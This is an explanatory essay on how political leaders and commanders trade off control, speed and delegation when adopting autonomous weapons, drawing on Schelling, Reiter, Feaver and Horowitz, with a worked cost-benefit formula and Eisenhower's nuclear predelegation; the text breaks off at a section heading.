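# How Leaders Weigh Control, Speed and Delegation in Autonomous Military Systems

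## The decisions at stake and who makes them

Autonomous military systems are weapons and software that carry out some part of the use of force, such as finding a target or firing at it, without a person directing each step. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades and are now buying far more capable ones. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the United States announced the command in September 2026 for its military drone operations. These systems intensify an old problem for political leaders and military commanders, who want to keep control of force but also to act quickly, and who cannot make every decision in a war personally.

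One reassuring view is that leaders prize control so highly that they will not hand the use of force to machines, whatever the technology allows. The political scientist Dan Reiter makes a detailed case for a version of this view in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). He disputes a theory that the economist Thomas Schelling developed in the 1950s and 1960s to explain how a country could make a threat of nuclear war believable when carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling argued that the country could tie its hands by making it impossible or very damaging to back down. Giving a computer the power to launch the war is the purest example, since no frightened human could then call it off. Reiter replies that states avoid tying their hands because they would rather keep the option of staying out of a war they do not want, even if their threats become less believable. In a later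 chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), he finds that no state has ever given a computer the power to launch a nuclear war.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that elected leaders have far too much confidence in themselves to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, or even to follow its advice against their own judgment, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by contrast, predicts that military leaders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines will inevitably conclude that the machines should replace the humans.

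These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Reiter writes about decisions to go to war. He argues that leaders limit their own freedom to decide only in narrow circumstances and as little as they can. He expects them to be strongly averse to doing so in decisions about war, because a mistake there could do so much harm. The opposing forecast is about the people who operate weapons. A leader could refuse to let a computer start a war but still let one choose which tank to hit.

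### Who decides on a war, an operation and a strike

The debate often runs together three decisions that normally belong to different people:

1. Starting or escalating a war. The political leader, meaning the head of government, normally decides this, in some countries with a cabinet or legislature. In China the authority to launch nuclear weapons rests with one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.
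2. Authorising an operation, such as a week of air strikes on an enemy's missile launchers. A commander, the officer who directs forces, normally decides this within aims and limits that the political leader has set.
3. Striking one target. A more junior commander normally decides this, or an operator, the person who works a weapon or reads its output.

In *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) describe similar strategic, operational and tactical levels of decision-making for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and they stress that decisions at one level influence the others. Governments in those talks broadly shared the aim of keeping humans in control, but they had proposed applying that control at quite different points, from the individual weapon to the whole process of choosing targets.

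The UN Charter restricts the resort to force, while international humanitarian law governs what armies do once the fighting has started. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that scholars and officials have concentrated on AI's use in fighting wars and neglected its use in deciding whether to start them.

A head of government cannot weigh every strike because there are too many. According to AI Frontiers, US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, which is about one every four minutes. The American and Israeli militaries used AI to track potential targets and assign them. The AI Frontiers article therefore describes heavy reliance on machines at lower levels of command, although it also expresses the most confidence in leaders' control of nuclear weapons. It attributes this difference to the tasks involved. Nuclear planners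 mostly aim at large targets that they chose long before, whereas a force hunting hidden missile launchers has to search, shoot, check the result and start again.

Delegating lower-level decisions can still affect those made at the top. Erskine and Miller raise the possibility that autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles will interact in volatile ways and set off an unintended escalation. A political leader might then find a war already under way despite having kept the formal authority to start one.

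### A subordinate, a rule or a machine

Delegation means giving a subordinate, a fixed rule or a machine the authority to make a decision.

Armies routinely delegate to subordinates. A battalion commander orders a company to take a bridge by dawn and leaves its captain to work out how, an approach many Western armies call mission command. The commander gives up some control by doing this. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that the idea of control conflicts with delegation even in all-human teams, where subordinate commanders have autonomy. But the captain knows what the order was for, can ask for guidance when the situation changes, and can refuse an unlawful order.

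A fixed rule takes effect whenever its trigger occurs, whatever the circumstances. An anti-tank mine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, which could be a farmer's tractor. The doomsday machine in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* also follows a fixed rule. An enemy attack triggers it, and nobody can intervene. The advantage of rules is consistency. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that a rules-based system follows the same logic each time, so its decisions are repeatable. Whoever writes the rule can know what will trigger it, but can't foresee every situation in which the trigger will occur.

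Other machines have to classify what they sense before they can act. In 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that can search an area before diving on a target. It reportedly uses AI to recognise, select and attack targets with no operator involved, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Whoever launches such a weapon cannot be certain which objects the software will identify as a target. This kind of recognition usually relies on neural networks, which learn patterns from data, and people often struggle to explain why a network produced a particular result. Some weapons, such as Israel's Harpy drone from the early 1990s, fall in between. The Harpy detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source, which is closer to following a rule than to recognising a vehicle by sight.

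Real systems can also combine these arrangements. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), it monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not contact the Soviet leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official. The transfer followed a rule, but a human received the authority, so Perimeter does not refute Reiter's claim that no state has let a computer start a war.

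The motives for delegating also differ. Reiter disputes the idea that states automate to remove human discretion and so make their threats believable. A commander who sends out a V2U just wants a weapon that keeps working after jamming has cut the radio link, so leaders' dislike of doomsday machines is weak evidence about how that commander will behave.

### Why control and speed conflict

Control is a leader's or commander's ability to decide whether their forces shoot, what they shoot at, and when they stop. Speed is how quickly a force acts on something after noticing it. The commander of a warship under missile attack may have to give up some control to respond in time.

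Suppose the ship's radar picks up a missile 15 kilometres away, skimming the sea at 300 metres per second. Before it arrives 50 seconds later, the crew has to judge whether the radar track is a missile, get the captain's approval, aim and fire, preferably early enough to try again after a miss. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has about 12 seconds for each. A captain who insists on approving every shot keeps control but may respond too late to save the ship. The captain can instead switch the defences to automatic, so that guns such as the Phalanx pick out and fire at incoming objects that meet preset criteria, but must then accept some risk that one of those objects is a friendly aircraft.

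The captain who flips that switch keeps some control, because people chose the criteria and when to activate the system, and someone can still turn it off. But the important human decision now comes before the attack, when the captain knows less about it. Even cautious governments have accepted this trade-off for defence. The U.S. Department of Defense, for example, has allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to protect crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, though not to select people as targets.

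This kind of time pressure is much rarer in higher-level decisions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that individual actions in cyber conflict are fast, but whole operations can be slow because people and bureaucracies have to work out what they want. Handing those larger decisions to a very capable machine might not remove the delay, since it would still need to find out what the people in charge wanted. More worryingly, the paper suggests that an organisation might delegate operational or strategic decisions out of fear, because it expects its adversary to do so, whether or not the machines are any good at them. Remarks published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, add that "machine speed" can be a misnomer and that militaries must demand time for human judgment. It is fair to ask of any proposal to automate how much of the time pressure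 comes from the enemy and how much from the military's own choices.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the human in the loop

The US military defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

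Public debate mostly uses different terms. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each engagement, on the loop if a person can watch and stop the weapon, and out of the loop if nobody does either. The ship's gun in automatic mode, with an officer at the off switch, has a human on the loop, but the US definition still counts it as autonomous.

Whether a weapon's operator is in the loop or on the loop depends as much on orders as on engineering. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the human in the loop. If both descriptions are right, a military could remove the approval step largely by changing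 its procedures.

The word "selected" is also ambiguous. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one at a time, it is unclear whether they are still attacking something a human chose. The broader standards also lack agreed meanings, both the "meaningful human control" that many states and campaigners want and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that US policy calls for.

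A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, and a human may accept or reject them. The human formally keeps control, but how much they exercise in practice depends on what they do with the recommendation. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US statement to the UN talks conceding that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment, if any. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that a request to approve or veto a specific strike reaches the human far too late in the process to be a solution.

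Two common errors affect how people treat such advice. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a missile launcher. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even when it is the more reliable guide, as when the officer overrules a correct warning because it came from a computer. Algorithm aversion would help keep humans in charge but make their decisions less accurate. Automation bias is the bigger threat to the reassuring view, because a leader who never gives up the final say can still approve whatever the system proposes. Erskine and Miller expect chatbots to make automation bias worse, since people credit a fluent machine with judgment that Erskine and Miller think it lacks.

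### What researchers have to go on

Researchers can't observe a president deciding whether to let a machine start a war, so the evidence is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls the evidence on AI's effect on nuclear stability "nascent" at best, and allows that AI's risks might make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it.

The view that leaders will not give up control rests mainly on historical research. Reiter concentrates on Cold War crises because American, Soviet and Chinese archives have released many of the documents. But the number of those crises is limited, and none of the leaders in them had a machine that could do what current AI does.

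The record of weapons already in service is more relevant to today's decisions, but armed forces keep much of it secret. Firlej and Taeihagh had to study US policy without the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire, because the military classifies them. Outsiders cannot always establish even whether a weapon acted autonomously. After a 2021 UN report on the civil war in Libya, some analysts concluded that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

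Surveys and experiments let researchers change one detail of a scenario and see what difference it makes, but the participants are seldom the people who would decide. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), for instance, measures public support for military AI in nine countries. Schwartz and Horowitz reached more than 100 serving British members of parliament, a rare sample of real politicians, but asked them how to respond to a Russian nuclear threat that a computer would carry out, not whether they would build such a system themselves.

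Wargames come closer to the actual choice because players can delegate and then face the results, though only within the game. Government policy documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. They record what a state permits its forces to do, but a commander with 50 seconds to act may do more or less than that.

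## Theories of when leaders delegate force to machines

A leader who lets a machine decide when to use force loses the chance to reconsider. Scholars disagree about when leaders will accept that loss, largely because they differ on what leaders might gain in return. Possible gains include a threat that enemies believe and a response that comes in time.

### Threats that nobody can take back

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) began his case for giving up choice with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit does little good, because every buyer has a reason to say that. He can instead make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet and prefers $16,000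 to no sale has to accept that price.

Schelling called the essence of such tactics a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The buyer's bet works only if the seller hears of it and can't pay the third party to cancel it. The buyer must also commit first. If the seller has already made a similar bet that she won't go below $19,000, the house stays unsold even though both wanted a deal. Schelling pointed out that this can happen when people bargain by letter, since each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. The nuclear equivalent would be two governments that had each made it impossible to back down before learning that the other had done the same.

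Reiter recounts how Schelling applied this reasoning to nuclear threats. In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with a general nuclear war. Since carrying out that threat would be suicidal, an enemy might well expect an American president to abandon the ally instead. Schelling's solution was to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" when the time came to carry out the threat.

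A machine that starts the war by itself leaves no room for choice, so it is the extreme case of Schelling's argument. Stanley Kubrick recruited Schelling as an adviser for *Dr. Strangelove*, and the film's plot depends on a condition from the house sale, that the other side must know about the commitment. The Soviets have switched on their doomsday machine but have not yet told anyone, so it cannot deter the American general who orders an attack.

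Schelling's later books, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), also developed a milder version, in which a leader gives up only some control. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers tied together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. A state could create a similar risk by giving launch authority to junior officers, who might use it when the leader would not.

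Schwartz and Horowitz extend the argument to machines. Their experiments with British politicians and voters found some, but inconsistent, support for the idea that a threat is more believable when a computer would carry it out. They stress that automating nuclear launch would be extremely dangerous even if it helped a state get its way.

### Leaders who want a way out

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) accepts that some ways of tying leaders' hands would work, and he thinks leaders avoid them for that reason. A leader who makes a threat that can't be withdrawn will have to go to war even if the war has become a terrible idea, for example because the enemy's attack was only a border skirmish or the ally provoked it. Reiter calls this "the wrong war". Because of the harm such a war could do, he predicts that leaders will not let computers start wars, with or without AI.

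Leaders can also look serious by doing what economists and political scientists call sinking costs. A government can spend heavily on an ally's defence before any crisis begins. The money is gone whatever happens later, so spending it suggests that the government cares about the ally, but it doesn't force anyone to fight. Reiter expects leaders to prefer this to tying their hands. The political scientist James Fearon argued the opposite in 1997, saying that leaders should generally tie their hands when they can, despite the greater risk of war. Both agree that binding yourself increases credibility and reduces flexibility, but they disagree about whether leaders value credibility or flexibility more.

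Reiter examines five ways of tying leaders' hands: automation, deliberately running a risk of accidental war, making alliance treaties and public promises, stationing small "tripwire" forces abroad, and having a leader who is mad or pretends to be. He finds leaders similarly reluctant to use any of them. Leaders have had very few opportunities to let a computer control a war, so the other four methods give his argument more evidence. But this means his prediction about AI relies heavily on how leaders have handled treaties and troops.

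Reiter presents his theory as a general claim about states and leaders, not an explanation of why some are more reluctant than others, so it is not much help in guessing which nuclear power would automate first. He also says that people may well choose to bind themselves in areas where inflexibility is less dangerous, such as constitutions or criminal sentencing guidelines. The same should be true of many smaller uses of force.

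### The always/never dilemma

Any government with nuclear weapons has to decide who can fire them. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, described this problem as the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off without one, but many measures that help with one goal hinder the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital stops a rogue colonel from firing the weapon, but it also makes the weapon useless if an enemy missile destroys the capital before anyone sends the code. Giving the colonel the code in advance solves that problem but allows him to fire without orders.

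Feaver distinguished two broad ways of running a nuclear force. Under assertive command, political leaders put more weight on never having a weapon used without authorization. They keep tight control, for example by holding the codes themselves or storing warheads away from the missiles. Under delegative command, leaders put more weight on always being able to use the weapons when ordered. Officers have both the weapons and the ability to use them, and leaders rely on training and discipline to prevent misuse.

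In his work on new nuclear powers, Feaver expected the choice to delegate to depend partly on warning time and partly on how far political leaders trust their officers. A government whose weapons could be destroyed within minutes has a strong reason to let officers fire them without waiting for the capital. But a president who fears a coup will hesitate to give generals working nuclear weapons, however little warning time there is. The choice is therefore hardest for a government with a small, exposed arsenal and an army it doesn't trust.

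A leader in this position who delegates launch to a machine exchanges the risk that an officer will disobey for the risk that a system following its instructions will act on bad information. The machine can sit in a bunker and survive the leader, and it won't join a coup or refuse an order out of conscience. But if it can launch without an order, it may do so because its sensors were wrong, which is the kind of event that "never" was supposed to rule out. An officer in the bunker could notice that the warning was odd.

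### When a state can afford to wait

How much a government needs such a machine depends on the consequences of responding late. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling compared the superpowers to duellists and observed that if both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, there would be "no advantage in jumping the gun" (quoted in Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*). In nuclear strategy, that assurance comes from a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Governments usually get one by hiding submarines at sea.

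Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Speed is one of the main attractions of automation, and a state that could still retaliate a week after an attack has little need for speed. In a podcast interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz said that for such a state "it doesn't matter how fast somebody is coming at you".

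Leaders of a state without that confidence may fear an attack, even a purely conventional one, that kills them before they can give any order. They might respond by planning to launch as soon as their sensors report incoming missiles, by giving officers launch authority in advance, or by automating part of the process. Horowitz thinks people worry too much about the United States here and should worry about North Korea, although he admits he has no idea what North Korea thinks. He also says Pakistan might be more tempted than most countries.

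AI might itself weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike. Drones could follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and seabed sensors could listen for submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz doubts that either would allow a successful first strike any time soon. An attacker would have to find all the trucks at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they drove off. But he notes that perception shapes what states do more than reality does. A government that merely believes its submarines can be detected may look for a faster way to retaliate.

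Russia is an awkward case for this theory because it has a very large nuclear arsenal, yet has shown more interest in delegation than the other major nuclear powers. It has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear weapon, and the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system. Horowitz suggests that Russia sees its conventional forces as inferior to America's and so expects to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but if even Russia can count as insecure, the theory needs a way to measure a state's confidence that doesn't depend on what the state automates. Horowitz raised a related objection himself in the Texas National Security Review interview, where he said one could argue that only the United States has a reliable second strike, in which case nearly every other nuclear power might have a reason to take these risks.

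Horowitz agrees with Reiter that leaders want control and a way out of unwanted wars, but he thinks the fear of a disabling first strike pushes them in the opposite direction. He thinks the desire for control has mostly prevailed so far, and he points to the governments that have publicly promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. But he adds that a government could keep such a promise and still adopt launch on warning or authorize its officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, since a human would remain involved in both cases.

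The type of government may also matter. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz argues that this could lead them to welcome machines. An autocrat might at first be reluctant to share power with an algorithm, but each officer it replaces is one fewer who could disobey a launch order or join a coup. AI Frontiers expects authoritarian leaders to be even less willing than elected ones to let a machine decide on nuclear war. These views are compatible if the autocrat keeps the decision for himself and uses machines only to replace the people who might not carry it out. In Feaver's terms, the distrust that stops a ruler from delegating to officers could make delegating to machines more attractive.

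### How trust in a machine changes

Leaders decide whether to delegate force to a system based on how reliable they believe it is, and their beliefs are often wrong. Horowitz proposes that these errors tend to occur in a particular order.

At first, people expect too much of a new technology. If an army starts using it then, operators stop checking its output and miss its mistakes. Horowitz gives the example of American Patriot missile batteries in 2003, which shot down friendly aircraft because operators were too confident that the system could tell friend from foe. He considers this stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability, since a government might trust an unreliable warning algorithm.

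Disappointment can then produce a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available, and the delay probably hurt their army. With nuclear warning systems, officers at this stage might ignore a good algorithm that would have identified a false alarm. If all goes well, experience eventually brings people's expectations into line with what the machine can do, which Horowitz calls calibration.

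A government could therefore become more or less willing to automate even if its enemies and arsenal stayed the same. The cycle does not always hold, however. Horowitz notes that some products, including DVD players, improved steadily without a burst of hype, and that an accident can make users distrustful again. He also thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, because sceptical officers would be more likely to catch an error.

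It's unclear how anyone could learn how far to trust an automated nuclear warning system. Users normally learn what a system can do by watching it succeed and fail, but there have been no nuclear missile attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train an algorithm on simulated ones. Horowitz responded in the Texas National Security Review interview that the people who watch for missiles have trained on simulations too. That is a fair reason to hold people and machines to the same standard, but it doesn't settle how far a leader should trust either.

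Horowitz writes that military AI is so new that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how it will affect nuclear stability. He expects researchers to learn more in the coming years about the link he proposes between second-strike confidence and automation. For now, the link is a reasoned prediction supported by a few suggestive cases, and Russia's case complicates it.

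### Automating because a rival might

Physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that competition would create pressure to automate even between strong states, whereas the theories above trace that pressure to a state's own weakness. They start from the delay in remote control. A remotely controlled drone has to send pictures to an operator, who has to think and send back a command. A drone that makes its own decisions avoids this delay and can shoot first. Once one country has such drones, its rivals have a strong reason to get them too.

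Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber defence. But he worried about facing a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and said that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete.

Whether two rivals race to automate their weapons depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose each would most like to be the only one with automated weapons, would least like to be the only one without them, and would rather that neither had them than that both did. Each then does better by automating, regardless of what the other does, so both automate even though both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

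Work's remark suggests a more hopeful possibility, that each side may most prefer that neither automates and would automate only to avoid falling behind. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as each side is confident that the other is holding back. That confidence is hard to gain. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside, and that the difference might be just a checkbox on a screen. No state would let a rival inspect its weapons software, and even if one did, it could change the software back minutes after the inspection.

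Schelling's threats are also hard to make credible when they depend on software. A state that claimed to have a doomsday computer would struggle to prove that it hadn't kept a secret off switch, just as a state that claimed to have no autonomous weapons would struggle to prove that.

Altmann and Sauer also worry about two automated forces meeting. For example, swarms of drones might face each other during a political crisis, each having to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second or risk destruction. One swarm might then mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. During the Cold War, people had time to discover that such alarms were false, because even a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

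Altmann and Sauer compare a runaway exchange between autonomous weapons to failures in automated commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. High-speed computerised trading played an essential part in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, and automatic rules stopped the fall by suspending trading. Two armies in a crisis would have no authority above them that could do the same. The comparison makes a runaway exchange easier to imagine, but it is little evidence of how likely one is. Armies test their weapons to prevent accidents, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders have a selfish reason to keep humans involved, since a faulty autonomous weapon could kill their own troops faster than anyone could intervene.

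In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz examines similar dangers by separating two features of autonomous weapons, their greater speed and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. He also considers the uncertainty about what military AI will be able to do and how rivals have programmed theirs. Separating speed from control is useful because a force can gain a lot of speed while losing only some control. In his Texas National Security Review interview, he contrasted autonomous combat aircraft, which would fight quickly but on missions people had given them, with a regional commander who let an algorithm run an entire campaign against a major power. He thought the second case was what really worried people.

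NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. A leader who isn't sure of winning may therefore prefer a slower war that leaves time to stop the fighting.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race, but warns that belief in one could lead countries to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. When Altmann and Sauer wrote, nobody yet had an operational autonomous weapon by their definition. Russia's reported use of the V2U drone fits their prediction that states would go ahead with such weapons. It fits their explanation less well, because the V2U's main attraction is its resistance to jamming, an advantage they mentioned but considered much less important than reaction speed.

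### A worked example

A simple formula makes it easier to see what these theories disagree about. Suppose that a leader is deciding, before a crisis, whether to let a machine respond to an attack without waiting for a human. Let q be the chance of an attack during the crisis, d the chance that a human response would come too late, and R the extra loss if it does. A machine that always responds in time saves q × d × R on average. But it may also respond to an attack that isn't happening. If f is the chance of such a false alarm and W the cost of acting on it, the machine loses f × W on average. The leader should automate if

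q × d × R > f × W

or, put differently, if f is below q × d × R ÷ W. All the numbers in the table are invented. The losses have no particular unit, and only the ratio of R to W matters within each row, so a country and a ship can both have an R of 100.

| Invented case | q | d | R | W | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear state that fears a disabling first strike | 0.01 | 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
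| The same state with a secure second strike | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| Ship under missile attack | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the machine saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 100, or 0.5. Acting on a false alarm loses 1,000, so automation is worthwhile only if the chance of a false alarm is below 1 in 2,000. The second row changes only d. Because the state can retaliate later, a slow human response rarely matters, so the machine must be ten times more reliable, with a false-alarm chance below 1 in 20,000. This is a numerical version of Horowitz's second-strike argument. The ship's captain should automate even if the chance of a false alarm is as high as 36 per cent, because an attack is likely, people are too slow, and shooting at the wrong object is bad but not ruinous.

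The gap is even clearer when someone has to show that the machine is good enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a false alarm is below 36 per cent, the navy would need only seven independent trials without a false alarm. The nuclear state in the first row has a stricter limit and would need about 6,000, or about 60,000 if it had a secure second strike. The nuclear trials would all have to be simulations, and nobody could be sure how closely they resembled a real crisis.

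Altmann and Sauer's argument corresponds to a change in d. If a rival's faster weapons raise d from 0.05 to 0.5, the state in the second row moves to the first, and a machine it had sensibly rejected may now seem worth having. Adopting it then raises d for the rival.

Schelling's argument is about q. If the enemy knows that the machine will respond, it may be less likely to attack in the first place. To include this, let L be the damage that an attack does even when the response is immediate, and suppose that automation changes the chance of attack from q to p. Without the machine the expected loss is q × (L + d × R), and with it the expected loss is p × L + f × W. The leader should therefore automate if

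(q − p) × L + q × d × R > f × W

If L is 1,000 in the first row and the machine halves the chance of attack from 0.01 to 0.005, deterrence saves 5, ten times as much as the faster response, and the break-even f rises to 0.0055, or about 1 in 180. But if the machine frightens the enemy into considering a first strike, and the chance of attack rises slightly to 0.011, that costs 1. This is more than the 0.5 saved by responding faster, so the leader should refuse even a machine that never gives a false alarm.

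Reiter's objection requires f to cover more than false alarms. A machine might also start the wrong war by responding to a real attack that the leader would have preferred to ignore or settle, such as a single missile fired by a rogue unit. If f covers every case where the machine would fight and the leader would not, it could be well above 1 in 2,000 even with perfect sensors. Better engineering would not lower it, since the leader may not know beforehand which wars they would want to avoid.

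The formula also treats humans as slow but never wrong. People sometimes act on false alarms too, and the probability that they do should be added to the machine's break-even figure. The formula assumes that the leader knows f. In Horowitz's period of overconfidence, a leader might believe that f is 0.0002 when it is 0.002, and automate when they should not. In a trust gap, they could overestimate f and fail to automate when they should. Finally, the formula leaves out the value a leader may place on control for its own sake, and an autocrat's fear of his own officers.

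Perhaps the formula's most important omission is the option of delegating to another person. It compares the machine only with a leader who might respond too late, but a leader who fears this can also authorise a general to act if the capital is destroyed. This also reduces d, and the general can still question whether the warning makes sense.

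## Nuclear command from Eisenhower to the Soviet Perimeter system

From the 1950s, American presidents secretly authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and nobody could reach the president. The Soviet leadership, which feared the same kind of attack, built the Perimeter system. These standing arrangements are the best documented evidence of what political leaders do when an enemy could strike faster than they can decide, because officers were supposed to follow them in a real war. Nobody ever had to, so the arrangements show what leaders were prepared to allow, but much less about how their subordinates would have behaved.

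### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

Strategists call this kind of advance authority predelegation. President Dwight Eisenhower first predelegated authority for air defence in the mid-1950s, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation covering other kinds of attack. Officials then spent about two years drafting detailed instructions, which Eisenhower reviewed closely, as the historian William Burr (2001) recounts in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

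The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the instructions for the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range nuclear bombers and missiles. He could use nuclear weapons when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President". His authority lasted only until someone could reach the president or a successor. The commanders responsible for Europe and the Atlantic also received instructions. According to Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, up to seven senior commanders had the authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

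Their authority depended on the attack. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson in 1964. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, obtained his summary.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or submarines are about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting the president |
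| Soviet forces attack US forces abroad | Make every effort to consult the president. If that fails, or only emergency action can avert a catastrophic defeat, use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Make every effort to consult the president. If that fails, the head of Strategic Air Command orders an attack on Soviet territory |

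Eisenhower delegated most freely in air defence, where time was shortest and he thought a mistake would do the least harm, much as the formula in the previous section would recommend. He considered using nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter". Feaver and Geers add that air-defence weapons are useful only for the very short time that bombers are in range, and that they would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, where they were less likely to provoke escalation. A mistake would still have done harm. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), American war plans provided for the use of thousands of these weapons against Soviet bombers.

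The rule for forces abroad is harder to explain as a response to decapitation, meaning an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off. Burr notes that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on those forces. If Warsaw Pact troops had suddenly overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower accepted this with reservations, partly because he believed Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves. The rule is awkward for Reiter's theory because a general might have started a nuclear war that the president would have preferred to avoid.

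Eisenhower worried most that the authority to use nuclear weapons would spread. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 staff analysis, noted that the draft instructions might extend it to the commanders of joint task forces and other mid-sized commands. At a meeting that June, Eisenhower said that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he conceded that the need for a fast response might require more delegation. In December he insisted that nobody pass the authority down to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and told the Pentagon to brief the commanders in person, so that they would all understand the instructions the same way.

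He also kept them secret. Only six or seven commanders were to read them, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State Dulles feared that allies would find out and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Schelling's kind of commitment works only if the enemy knows about it, so Eisenhower was probably trying to make sure the United States could respond, rather than to make its threats more believable.

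Written conditions only work if commanders respect them. Feaver and Geers report that General Curtis LeMay, who then led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy the planes on the ground. That would have been a first strike based on his own judgment of Russian intentions. Eisenhower was confident that his commanders would not exceed their instructions, but LeMay's remark suggests that relying on them was risky.

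### What later presidents kept

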